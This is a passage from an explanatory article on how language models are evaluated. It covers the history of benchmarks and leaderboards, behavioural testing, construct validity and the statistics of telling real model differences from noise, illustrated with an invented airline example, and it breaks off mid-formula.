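# Evaluating language models: leaderboards, behavioural tests and the case for a science of evaluation

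## Benchmarks, leaderboards and behavioural tests

Evaluating a language model means testing what it can do and how often it goes wrong. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer text a user gives it. Nobody can determine its abilities by reading its code, so developers, buyers and regulators depend on tests. Most published tests are benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a scoring rule, and many comparisons between models come from leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models. A smaller tradition, behavioural testing, checks one specific behaviour at a time and takes its methods from software engineering. Critics argue that the field relies too heavily on leaderboards and that evaluation needs to become more scientific.

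### From a task to a rank

A task is an ability that someone wants a model to show, such as answering questions about a passage. A benchmark is one attempt to measure that ability, using particular items from a particular kind of text and a rule for scoring the answers. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) give the example of multiple-choice reading comprehension, a task that the Cosmos benchmark tests by counting correct answers to questions about a sample of personal narratives in English. They point out that nobody has a general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task.

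Most benchmarks score models on a held-out test set, which developers keep out of training, though its items usually come from the same source as the training items. A model that had seen the test items could repeat the answers from memory, so its score would be a poor guide to how it handles new ones.

In an invented example, an airline is choosing between two models, A and B, to label customers' messages and draft replies. Its staff label 200 past messages as complaints, booking changes, lost baggage and so on, and write 200 questions about the fare rules. Neither model has seen these messages or questions. Model A labels 178 messages and answers 150 questions correctly, while model B gets 174 and 162 right.

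| Model | Labelling messages | Fare-rule questions | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 75% | 82% | 2 |
| B | 87% | 81% | 84% | 1 |

The rank comes from turning counts into percentages, averaging them and sorting the models by that average. On labelling alone, A would have come first. The rank also leaves out the margin. B would hold the same place whether it led by two points or twenty. A leaderboard applies this arithmetic to any number of models and publishes the result. Some leaderboards, such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), instead rank models by people's votes on which of two answers is better.

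### How shared tests came to organise the field

Shared tests owe much of their standing to a funding problem. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), governments and companies had grown wary of artificial intelligence by the mid-1980s because it so often fell short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, proposed stricter evaluation as the solution. He enlisted NIST, the US standards institute, to build shared collections of recorded speech, and judged his programme by how well systems recognised this speech. One collection, TIMIT, reached researchers as a prototype CD-ROM in December 1988. It held 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers, already split into training and test sets.

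The rules mattered as much as the data. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), the sponsors wanted protection against "glamour and deceit". A neutral agent, NIST, applied an agreed measure to shared data, and participants had to reveal their methods to the sponsor and each other when the results came out. This became known as the Common Task Framework. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits it with turning researchers away from grand claims about general intelligence and towards concrete problems with public training data and unseen test data.

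Accounts differ on how the early tests affected the field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, was an embarrassment that helped bring on an "AI winter", because the most advanced systems could not beat plain statistical methods. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, place the winter earlier and credit Wayne's evaluations with reviving funding. Both accounts can be partly right, since the tests discredited research based on hand-written rules and symbols and helped bring in funding for the statistical research that replaced it. The tests also changed researchers' daily habits. In a passage that Barocas and colleagues quote, Church recalled that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour.

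Other parts of machine learning adopted this pattern. From 1987, David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, gave researchers free access to a growing collection of datasets, which let them compare their results with earlier ones. Yann LeCun kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In February 1999 it listed 28 methods, with error rates from 12.0% down to 0.7%. The ImageNet challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, did the same for photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals so clearly that it set off the boom in deep learning.

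SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, was a landmark for written language. Annotators wrote its questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) then combined nine existing datasets into *GLUE*, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Its tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The test answers for four of the datasets stayed private. Developers ran their systems on the test items and uploaded the output to a website, which ranked the systems by their unweighted average score across tasks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how the field came to treat this average as a general marker of progress.

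Scores on GLUE rose very quickly. A system built on ELMo, an early method for learning from unlabelled text, scored 66.5, OpenAI's first GPT model 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported in *SuperGLUE* that the best score had reached 88.4 by early July 2019, above the human estimate of 87.1. They introduced a harder successor, also called SuperGLUE, which kept two of GLUE's tasks and added six chosen from about 30 proposals. They again weighted all tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for other weights. Bowman and Dahl found that by 2021 systems were near or above the human scores on all nine GLUE tasks, and that SuperGLUE was saturated too, meaning that the best models scored too near the maximum to be told apart. The cycle has sped up since, and in October 2026 Quanta Magazine described new benchmarks as appearing and falling "with clockwork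 regularity".

Claims that models score "above human" on GLUE need care because the human figure came from non-experts. A model can also learn from the training data which label annotators usually choose for ambiguous items, and so outscore any single person who reports an honest reading. Bowman and Dahl suspect that this explains some reports of superhuman scores.

### High scores and simple failures

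While average scores rose, researchers kept finding easy cases that the leading systems got wrong. The clearest demonstration concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI, one of GLUE's nine datasets, tests this task. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were taking a shortcut by answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. When this shortcut applies in MNLI's training data, it usually gives the right answer, with 2,158 examples that fit it and only 261 that contradict it.

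To test whether models use this shortcut, the three researchers wrote sentence templates and generated 30,000 pairs from them. The shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge", although the words are the same. After training on MNLI, BERT scored well on MNLI's own test set but got 0% of these swapped pairs right, where guessing would have got 50%. It got 39% right on pairs with a conjunction, which is still below chance. Adding examples of this kind to the training data made the failures less severe, so the training data was probably a large part of the cause.

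BERT dates from 2018, and its 0% does not show how a current model handles word order. The explanation of how it could get a high score and still make a gross error remains useful. MNLI's test items came from the same source as its training items. If contradicting cases are rare in both, a model can ignore them with little effect on its score.

GLUE's creators had foreseen some of this and supplied about 1,100 hand-made examples alongside the leaderboard for analysing errors, each tagged with a feature of language such as double negation. On a scale where 0 is uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, human annotators scored 0.80 on this set. Wang and colleagues reported that the models of 2019 scored 0.42 on it, even though those models were ahead of humans on the main average.

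### Testing one behaviour at a time

Software engineers have long used behavioural testing, also known as black-box testing, to find such faults. A tester chooses an input, decides beforehand what a correct system should do with it, and checks the output, without needing to know how the system works inside. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to language models with CheckList, a method and tool for writing such tests.

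One of their tests begins with the sentence "I didn't love the food." They turned it into a template with three slots: a negation ("didn't", "can't say I"), a positive verb ("love", "like") and a thing ("food", "flight", "service"). A program then filled in every combination. Every resulting sentence is a mild complaint, so the correct label is known in advance and nobody has to annotate each sentence. When the researchers tested Google's commercial sentiment-detection service in November 2019, its failure rate, the share of cases in which a model does not do what the tester expects, was 76.4%. That was startlingly high for a product that customers were paying for, but it is not evidence about how Google's present models perform.

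An average over ordinary messages could easily have hidden the problem. Suppose 4 of the airline's 200 messages contain a negated compliment, such as "I can't say I enjoyed the flight". A model that mislabels all four loses two percentage points, but the airline couldn't tell why from the total score of 89%. Testing the model on a hundred such sentences would reveal the fault immediately. The airline could run this test on both models without access to their training data or internal workings, which suppliers seldom give buyers.

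### The objections to leaderboards

The hourly self-testing that Church described carries a risk known as Goodhart's law, usually stated in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The airline's 200 messages are useful because they represent the many thousands still to come. If the airline published them and promised the contract to the top scorer, a supplier could train its model on close imitations of those 200. The model's score would rise, but its handling of other messages might not improve. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reads the law as a caution against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement, though he also thinks benchmarks have driven progress despite their faults.

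Two reviews have gathered objections to benchmarks beyond Goodhart's law. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) drew on 107 survey papers from across machine learning and separated flaws within a benchmark from failures of its results to carry over elsewhere. Within a benchmark, wrong labels, copies of test items in the training data, test sets that are too small and carelessly tuned competing models can all make a model look better than its competitors when it isn't. So can the scoring software. Different settings of one standard measure of translation quality moved scores by up to 1.8 points, while only 0.14 points separated the top two systems on one dataset. As an example of results that didn't carry over, a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains doctors use to treat them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson,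 Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the complaints into nine groups, several of which concern people and institutions more than statistics. Companies use high scores as marketing, which discourages them from looking hard for weaknesses, and researchers keep citing familiar benchmarks after others have shown their flaws. Many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure, most cover only text, and safety tests are almost entirely in English. It is also hard to tell from a ranking when or why a model fails.

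These reviews are better evidence of what can go wrong with benchmarks than of how often it does. Eriksson and colleagues included only papers mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, so their count cannot show what share of benchmarks is unsound. Liao and colleagues also report that years of reusing the same test items had caused little or none of the commonly feared overfitting (tuning to those items at the expense of new ones) on several popular benchmarks, including ImageNet and SQuAD.

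### What a science of evaluation would require

Those who call for a "science" of evaluation mostly want habits that other fields already have. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* describes current practice as ad hoc and asks for formal procedures grounded in a theory of measurement. The first step is to make a falsifiable claim about what a score predicts. For example, the airline might claim that the model with the higher labelling score will send fewer complaints to the wrong desk next month.

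It also means having tests that people can trust. Church and Hestness borrow two standards from psychology, reliability and validity. A reliable test gives much the same result when repeated, and a valid one measures what its users take it to measure. The last requirement is repeated refinement. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) calls for this alongside lasting institutional investment, and takes the testing of bridges, medicines and food as its models. If the airline picks A for its labelling score and A then misdirects more complaints than B did in a trial, the prediction has failed. The staff would have to find out what their 200 messages left out and change the test before using it again.

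## Stating what the evaluation is meant to measure

The airline's claim that a higher labelling score would mean fewer misdirected complaints was more definite than the starting point of most evaluations. Even the managers in this invented example first asked for a model that "understands our customers". Understanding is a construct, an abstract quality that testers can't measure directly and must infer from what they observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, and people who evaluate language models now apply it to "reasoning" and "safety", which are just as hard to observe.

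### From a vague aim to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a framework from the social sciences to divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could see. The instrument is the set of procedures that produces the numbers, and the measurements are those numbers.

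At the airline, the background concept is a muddled set of reasonable wishes. The head of customer service wants messages to reach the right desk at the first attempt. The lawyers want replies that never promise a refund the fare rules don't allow. The agents, who check every draft before it goes out, want drafts they don't have to rewrite. Marketing wants the replies to sound warm.

To systematise the concept, the staff have to choose among these wishes and write the choice down. For labelling, they decide that the correct label is the desk that can resolve the message. A customer might report a lost bag and also ask to change her flight home, so they add that the more urgent request determines the label. For replies, they pick three observable signs, which Wallach and colleagues would call indicators: the draft states the fare rule correctly, answers every question the customer asked, and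 promises only what the airline owes. They also record their decision to leave out warmth.

They must also decide how to combine the signs, and this choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose the staff check 100 drafts from each model (the numbers are invented). Model A meets each of the three conditions in 90 drafts and model B in 85, so A has the better average. But A's 30 failures are spread across 30 drafts, which leaves 70 that an agent could send unchanged, while B's 45 failures fall in 20 drafts, which leaves 80. If a good draft is one that an agent can send unchanged, B is the better model.

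The instrument puts the definition into practice. The airline needs judges, who might be agents, lawyers or a model grader (a language model that scores another model's answers). Human judges need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot round to show where they disagree. The staff can then apply the instrument and obtain measurements, such as the 89% and 87% that A and B scored on labelling. How to interpret these scores depends on where the messages came from. If the staff took all 200 from one quiet week in February, the scores would be a poor guide to performance during a week of strikes.

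Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets more people take part in the debate. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a test for text that demeans social groups, in which the definition lists patterns such as comparing a group to animals. A disabled person with no technical knowledge might object that the list omits a familiar pattern, calling disabled people "inspirational". A software bug that leaves one pattern out of the total is a fault in the instrument, so changing the definition would not fix it.

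Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, came with only broad definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. If their answers differed, it is hard to know what the benchmark scores measure.

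Once an instrument exists, its users need evidence that it works. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds, which the airline could gather as follows.

| Kind of validity | What the airline would check |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the scoring guidelines look reasonable to the agents? |
| Content | Do they cover the important parts of the job, and combine them as intended? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with another trusted measure of the same quality, such as a senior agent's review? |
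| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of something else, such as the length of a draft? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what the airline already knows, for instance that messages with two requests are harder to label? |
| Predictive | Do the scores forecast something outside the test, such as how often agents rewrite drafts? |
| Consequential | What follows from measuring in this way, for example for customers who write in broken English? |

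An instrument can do well on some of these and badly on others, so validity is rarely a yes-or-no question. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that a benchmark can return the same score every time while leaving out much of the construct. The evidence is also specific to a particular use, so an instrument that works for this airline's English messages would need checking again before a hotel chain adopted it.

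### Why no test set stands for "general" ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that no score measures general language understanding. If so, the airline can't skip all this by choosing the model with the best published score. The paper's title comes from a 1974 children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to show everything in the whole wide world. He walks through "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall" until he reaches a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside.

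The argument is roughly that "language understanding" has no clear boundary or agreed list of parts, so benchmark designers have no basis for choosing which tasks to include. They use what is available and convenient. GLUE, for instance, included only English tasks that involved classifying sentences or pairs of sentences, and it did not systematically test how people mean more than they literally say. It also mixed knowledge of the language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which is unlimited. On this view, adding tasks would not solve the problem, because the list could never be complete.

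The overstatement has had practical effects. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE consists of eight English-language tasks, and results on them could not support that claim.

The fact that a benchmark is finite does not by itself establish the conclusion, though. A pollster can learn a good deal about millions of voters from a thousand of them because she can draw the thousand at random from a known electorate, and the airline can sample its messages in the same way. A "general" benchmark has no defined population of language tasks from which to draw a fair sample. The argument is therefore strong against the claim that a model understands language, but weak against the claim that it can sort this airline's mail. Raji and colleagues would accept this, since they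 do not deny that benchmarks are useful and they recommend building them for concrete, well-scoped tasks. For broader questions about a model's behaviour, they suggest other methods, including behavioural tests.

They offer no data, however, on the more practical question of whether a collection of varied benchmarks can still forecast how a model will do on a new one, even if nobody can say what population the collection represents. Several studies from 2026 bear on that question.

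### Four criteria for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl, writing in the same year, wanted to repair shared benchmarks for language understanding. They set four criteria:

1. A good score should imply that the model performs the task robustly within the domain the benchmark covers.
2. The test items should have accurate and unambiguous labels.
3. The test set should be large and hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
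4. The benchmark should reveal plausibly harmful social biases, and should not reward developers for building biased models.

They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task then met all four criteria, and that collecting only items that current models get wrong would not fix this. Only the first criterion concerns construct validity. It can be checked, because a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should also appear on any other reasonable test data for the same task and domain.

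Each common source of items makes the first criterion hard to meet. Experts tend to write items about the phenomena they study, and crowdworkers produce many repetitive, easy cases. Naturally occurring text avoids both problems, but for many tasks it doesn't exist in a usable form, and the questions people ask a real product reflect what they think it can do. The airline already has naturally occurring messages, but it should check whether they came through an old chatbot, because customers may have learned to ask that chatbot only simple things.

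### What 445 benchmarks reported

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark designers do this work. It reviews 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut them to 522. On a sample of 50 papers that people had also labelled, the model's screening reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed papers and false alarms) of 84%. Then 29 experts read the 522 papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

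Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% concerned something whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had either a disputed definition or none. In 12.3% of cases the designers took all their items from data already at hand, and in another 27.0% they took some. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

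*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites this review and concludes that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The counts don't support so strong a conclusion, because the reviewers recorded what papers reported, and a designer who writes nothing about validity may still have built a sound test. Disputed definitions also partly reflect the subject, since no amount of care will settle what harmlessness is. The review is itself limited, because most papers had a single main reader, and agreement beyond chance was moderate on the 46 that two people read (0.52, where 1 is perfect). It also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The review does show that readers usually can't assume a benchmark is valid based on the paper that introduced it.

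Bean and colleagues used their findings to make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Designers should define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should acknowledge the limits of any reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, and compare models statistically. They should also analyse the models' errors and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, illustrates the advice on choosing items. The exam writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark made of AIME questions will not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers.

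The reviewers then applied their own list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its designers described the problems clearly, wrote them from scratch and compared models over repeated runs. They also gave their own model a calculator, because a model might reason correctly but make arithmetic mistakes. But they published no error analysis, and models later did markedly worse on a fresh set of similar problems, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. The reviewers judged GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but were more doubtful that its scores measure "logical reasoning".

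The checklist would be useful to the airline as well as to a researcher. To follow "Measure only the phenomenon", the staff would have to check, for instance, whether model A lost marks because it misunderstood a message or because it wrote "baggage" where the scoring software expected "lost baggage".

### Do different benchmarks measure different things?

Checklists examine how someone built a test, but researchers can also examine the scores. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. This pattern would be evidence of convergent validity. A weaker correlation with scores on a history quiz would be evidence of discriminant validity. If the correlation with the history quiz is just as strong, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

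Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked both patterns by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks of "reasoning" and of "knowledge" ranked the models so similarly that the labels did not distinguish different abilities. By contrast, safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked models quite differently. Desai and colleagues caution that this does not necessarily mean the benchmarks are badly built, because "bias" may cover several unrelated things. *BenchBrowser* (2026) likewise found pairs of benchmarks that seemed to target the same skill but ranked some models in reverse order.

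Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is often the only bias result in the announcement of a commercial model. One BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise this score by improving the model's reasoning without much changing its prejudices.

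Researchers can take such comparisons further with factor analysis, a method from psychology. It assumes that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus an error peculiar to that benchmark:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one model's scores, *f* its hidden abilities (called factors), *L* the table of weights and *e* the errors. The researcher observes only the scores and uses a computer to estimate the rest. In a structural test of validity, the researcher checks whether a group of benchmarks has a factor of its own. In a predictive test, the researcher hides one benchmark, forecasts its scores from the others, and checks which description of the models' abilities gives the better forecast.

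When language models' benchmark scores are analysed, one factor tends to account for most of the variation the benchmarks share. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size. He analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and models' scores on it rose with their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

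His alternative, which he released in February 2026, builds size into the equation:

*x′* = *L*(*w* log *n*) + *e*

Here *n* is the number of parameters, and *w* describes how quickly each ability grows with *n*. The scores *x′* are the original scores, rescaled to straighten the S-shaped curve that accuracy tends to follow as models grow. Kearns found three sizeable factors instead of the one dominant factor, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. He interprets them as simple counting and parsing, reasoning and intuition about meaning, and keeping track of several steps.

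This method is promising, but there is little evidence for it so far. The rescaling seems to be the main reason the dominant factor broke up, because a version with rescaled scores and no term for size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). To test prediction, Kearns hid each set of questions in turn and forecast the scores of the better models. His method beat the leading alternative on 12 of the 19 sets, and its average error was lower (1.16 against 1.47), but chance could easily produce a gap of that size (*p* = 0.64).

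### When two tests of validity disagree

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tool use, measure anything beyond general test-taking. He ran a structural and a predictive test on the same current scores and got opposite answers. He used the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. Zhu fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before he began.

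The economic benchmarks failed the structural test. Because newer models do better on nearly everything, Zhu adjusted for release date. The rule Zhu had chosen in advance then found only one factor. A second factor would have needed a strength of 1.57 to stand out from random data, but the observed value was 0.91.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and forecast its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained about 77% of the variation, and a three-factor description explained about 81%. The reduction in error was small but clearly above zero, so the scores contained some information that a single number does not capture.

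The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the three-factor description also improved forecasts of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more than it did for the economic ones. Its success therefore does not show that economic benchmarks measure something of their own. Each forecast of an economic benchmark could also draw on the other three, and Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four at once. The three-factor description did better with linear forecasting methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Zhu's recommendation that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should name the test it passed still stands despite these qualifications. He also suggests that designers run both tests before they present a new benchmark as a measure of something new.

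The 77% also bears on the question that Raji and colleagues left open. A plain average of eleven benchmarks predicted a twelfth rather well, so a finite collection can be informative about a test outside it, whether or not we call the collection "general". But the twelfth was another benchmark, and nobody has shown that such an average predicts equally well how models handle an airline's email. Much of the shared variation also followed release date, so if models A and B came out in the same month, the average would help the airline less than the 77% suggests.

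### Ranking without a theory

Many practitioners would reply that this is more than they need. They want to know which model to use, and a benchmark can rank models usefully even if nobody has settled what "understanding" is. Wallach and colleagues report hearing a version of this argument, that current evaluations "kind of work and everyone uses them". They answer that "kind of" is not good enough now that these systems are used in so many settings.

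*The Benchmarking Epistemology* offers a better defence of the practitioners' view. It treats a benchmark as an instrument for measuring predictive performance on one specific problem. The benchmark is used to estimate a model's expected error, which is the average error it would make on endless new cases from the same population. This requires no theory of the mind or of language, but it does rest on assumptions, including that the test cases come from the population the user cares about and that developers did not train the model on them.

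This is enough for the airline's labelling. Each message has a correct desk, the staff can say which it is, and next month's messages will probably resemble last month's, so the airline can choose between A and B without defining "understanding". The defence fails when people disagree about what counts as an error, as they do over draft replies. On the invented figures, A ranks higher if the airline averages the three conditions and B ranks higher if a draft must meet all of them, so the staff must choose a definition before they can rank the two.

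## Telling a real difference between models from noise

Even for labelling, where the airline can say what counts as an error, its first result was weak evidence of a difference between the models. Model A labelled 178 of the 200 messages correctly and model B labelled 174, so a different 200 messages might have put B ahead.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses a method from the experimental sciences. He treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. The score then estimates how the model would do on that population, and standard formulas give the likely error.

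### The error in one score

The standard error is the typical amount by which a measured score would vary if the testers drew the items afresh. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, it is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For model A, the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 200), or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 84.7% to 93.3%. If the staff repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many messages.

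Suppose the staff now label 1,000 new messages from across the whole year, strikes and storms included. Both models do worse on this harder mix, with A at 81% and B at 80% (these numbers are invented too). The standard errors are 1.2 and 1.3 points. If each model had labelled its own separate sample of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

which is about 1.8 points. A's lead would then be 1 point, plus or minus 3.5.

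### Why pairing helps

In fact both models labelled the same 1,000 messages, and the staff can use that.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 750 | 60 |
| A wrong | 50 | 140 |

On 890 messages the models were both right or both wrong, so the difference between their scores is zero. Only the other 110 separate them. If *a* is the share of messages that only A gets right and *b* the share that only B gets right, the paired standard error is

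SE(paired) = √( (*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n* )

With *a* = 0.06 and *b* = 0.05, this gives 1.05 points. A's lead is 1 point, plus or minus about 2, so the interval runs from roughly −1 to +3, which is compatible with B being slightly better.

Pairing narrows the interval because some messages are hard for any model. With separate samples, A might lead merely because it drew more of the easy ones. With a shared sample, that luck affects both scores and largely cancels when the staff subtract one from the other. The stronger the correlation *r* between the models' item scores, the more cancels:

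SE(paired)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* × SE(A) × SE(B)

Here *r* is about 0.65, and the airline would need nearly three times as many messages to get the same precision from separate samples. The calculation needs either the item-by-item results or this correlation, so a buyer who has only two published averages can't do it. Miller therefore asks developers to publish paired differences and correlations alongside their scores.

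The usual significance test for such data, McNemar's test, also uses only the disagreements. It divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, which here gives (60 − 50)² / 110, or about 0.91. The result must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the conventional 5% level. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur in about a third of samples.

### How many items a comparison needs

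A non-significant result is weak evidence that two models are equal, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. A test's power is the chance that it detects a true difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

The staff will call a difference significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one, δ. For 80% of them to clear the line, δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.80 in all. The standard error is √(*v*/*n*), where *v* is the variance of the difference on a single item (0.1099 for the airline). Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

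*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / δ² = 7.85 × 0.1099 / 0.01² ≈ 8,600

So the airline would need about 8,600 messages, labelled by both models, to have a good chance of confirming a one-point lead. With 1,000, its chance is about one in six. But 1,000 messages are enough to detect a gap of about 2.9 points, and if the managers wouldn't change supplier for less than that, they don't need more messages and can choose on price. Miller calculates that a similar case with a three-point gap needs 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

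Small tests also exaggerate the differences they find to be significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a new model that is truly two points better than the old one and agrees with it on 90% of items. A test of 500 items has a power of about 25%. Since only unusually large measured gaps reach significance, the significant ones exaggerate the true gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to 1.1.

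The same researchers estimated the smallest improvement that each accuracy-based dataset in GLUE could reliably detect. For SST-2, a film-review dataset with 1,821 test items and a best score of 97.2%, it was about 1.0 point. Papers claiming a new record on SST-2 had reported an average gain of 0.57 points. Card and colleagues also estimated that about half of 57 claimed improvements in 14 papers would have passed a significance test, which most of the papers had not reported. The researchers had to predict how often the models agreed, but their estimates suggest that many moves at the top of the GLUE leaderboard were too small to interpret.

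### From 98% to 98.1%

As models improve, the gaps between them shrink. Bowman and Dahl say a benchmark must be able to detect any difference that matters. They point out that going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes 5% of the errors, just as going from 80% to 81% does. Citing Card and colleagues, they add that detecting the smaller gain takes "two orders of magnitude more evaluation data".

The factor of 100 arises because the gap δ is ten times smaller and *n* is inversely proportional to δ². But *n* also depends on *v*, which is very nearly the share of items on which the models disagree, so the factor is 100 only if that share stays the same. At 98% accuracy, it can't stay at the airline's 11%. Two models with error rates of 2.0% and 1.9% can disagree on at most 3.9% of items, even if they never get the same item wrong.

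| Assumption about disagreement | 80% v. 81% | Items needed | 98% v. 98.1% | Items needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 11% | 8,600 | 11% (impossible) | 863,000 | 100 |
| Rises to the most possible at 98% | 11% | 8,600 | 3.9% | 306,000 | 35 |
| Falls in step with the errors | 11% | 8,600 | 1.1% | 86,000 | 10 |
| Follows the pattern on GLUE | 12.5% | 9,800 | 1.6% | 126,000 | 13 |

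The last row uses an equation that Card and colleagues fitted to the predictions of ten strong models on GLUE. It predicts how often two models agree from the lower of their accuracies and the gap between them, and accounts for 97% of the variation in agreement. By this estimate, the smaller gain needs about 13 times as much data, which is closer to one order of magnitude than two. The models were all from around 2018 to 2020, and a pair built in very different ways might share fewer errors. Anyone planning a comparison can run both models on a few hundred items and count how often they disagree, instead of estimating it.

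Bowman and Dahl's practical conclusion still holds after the correction. Few benchmarks have 86,000 test items, let alone 126,000, so a benchmark on which the best models score 98% can rarely rank them.

### Related items and repeated runs

These formulas assume that the items are independent. A customer whose bag is missing may write five times in two days, and a model that misreads the first message will probably misread the rest. If the airline's 1,000 messages came from 200 such conversations, and the models always got a whole conversation right or wrong, the staff would have only 200 independent observations. Real data usually fall somewhere in between, and a clustered standard error allows for this by adding the correlations within each group:

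SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

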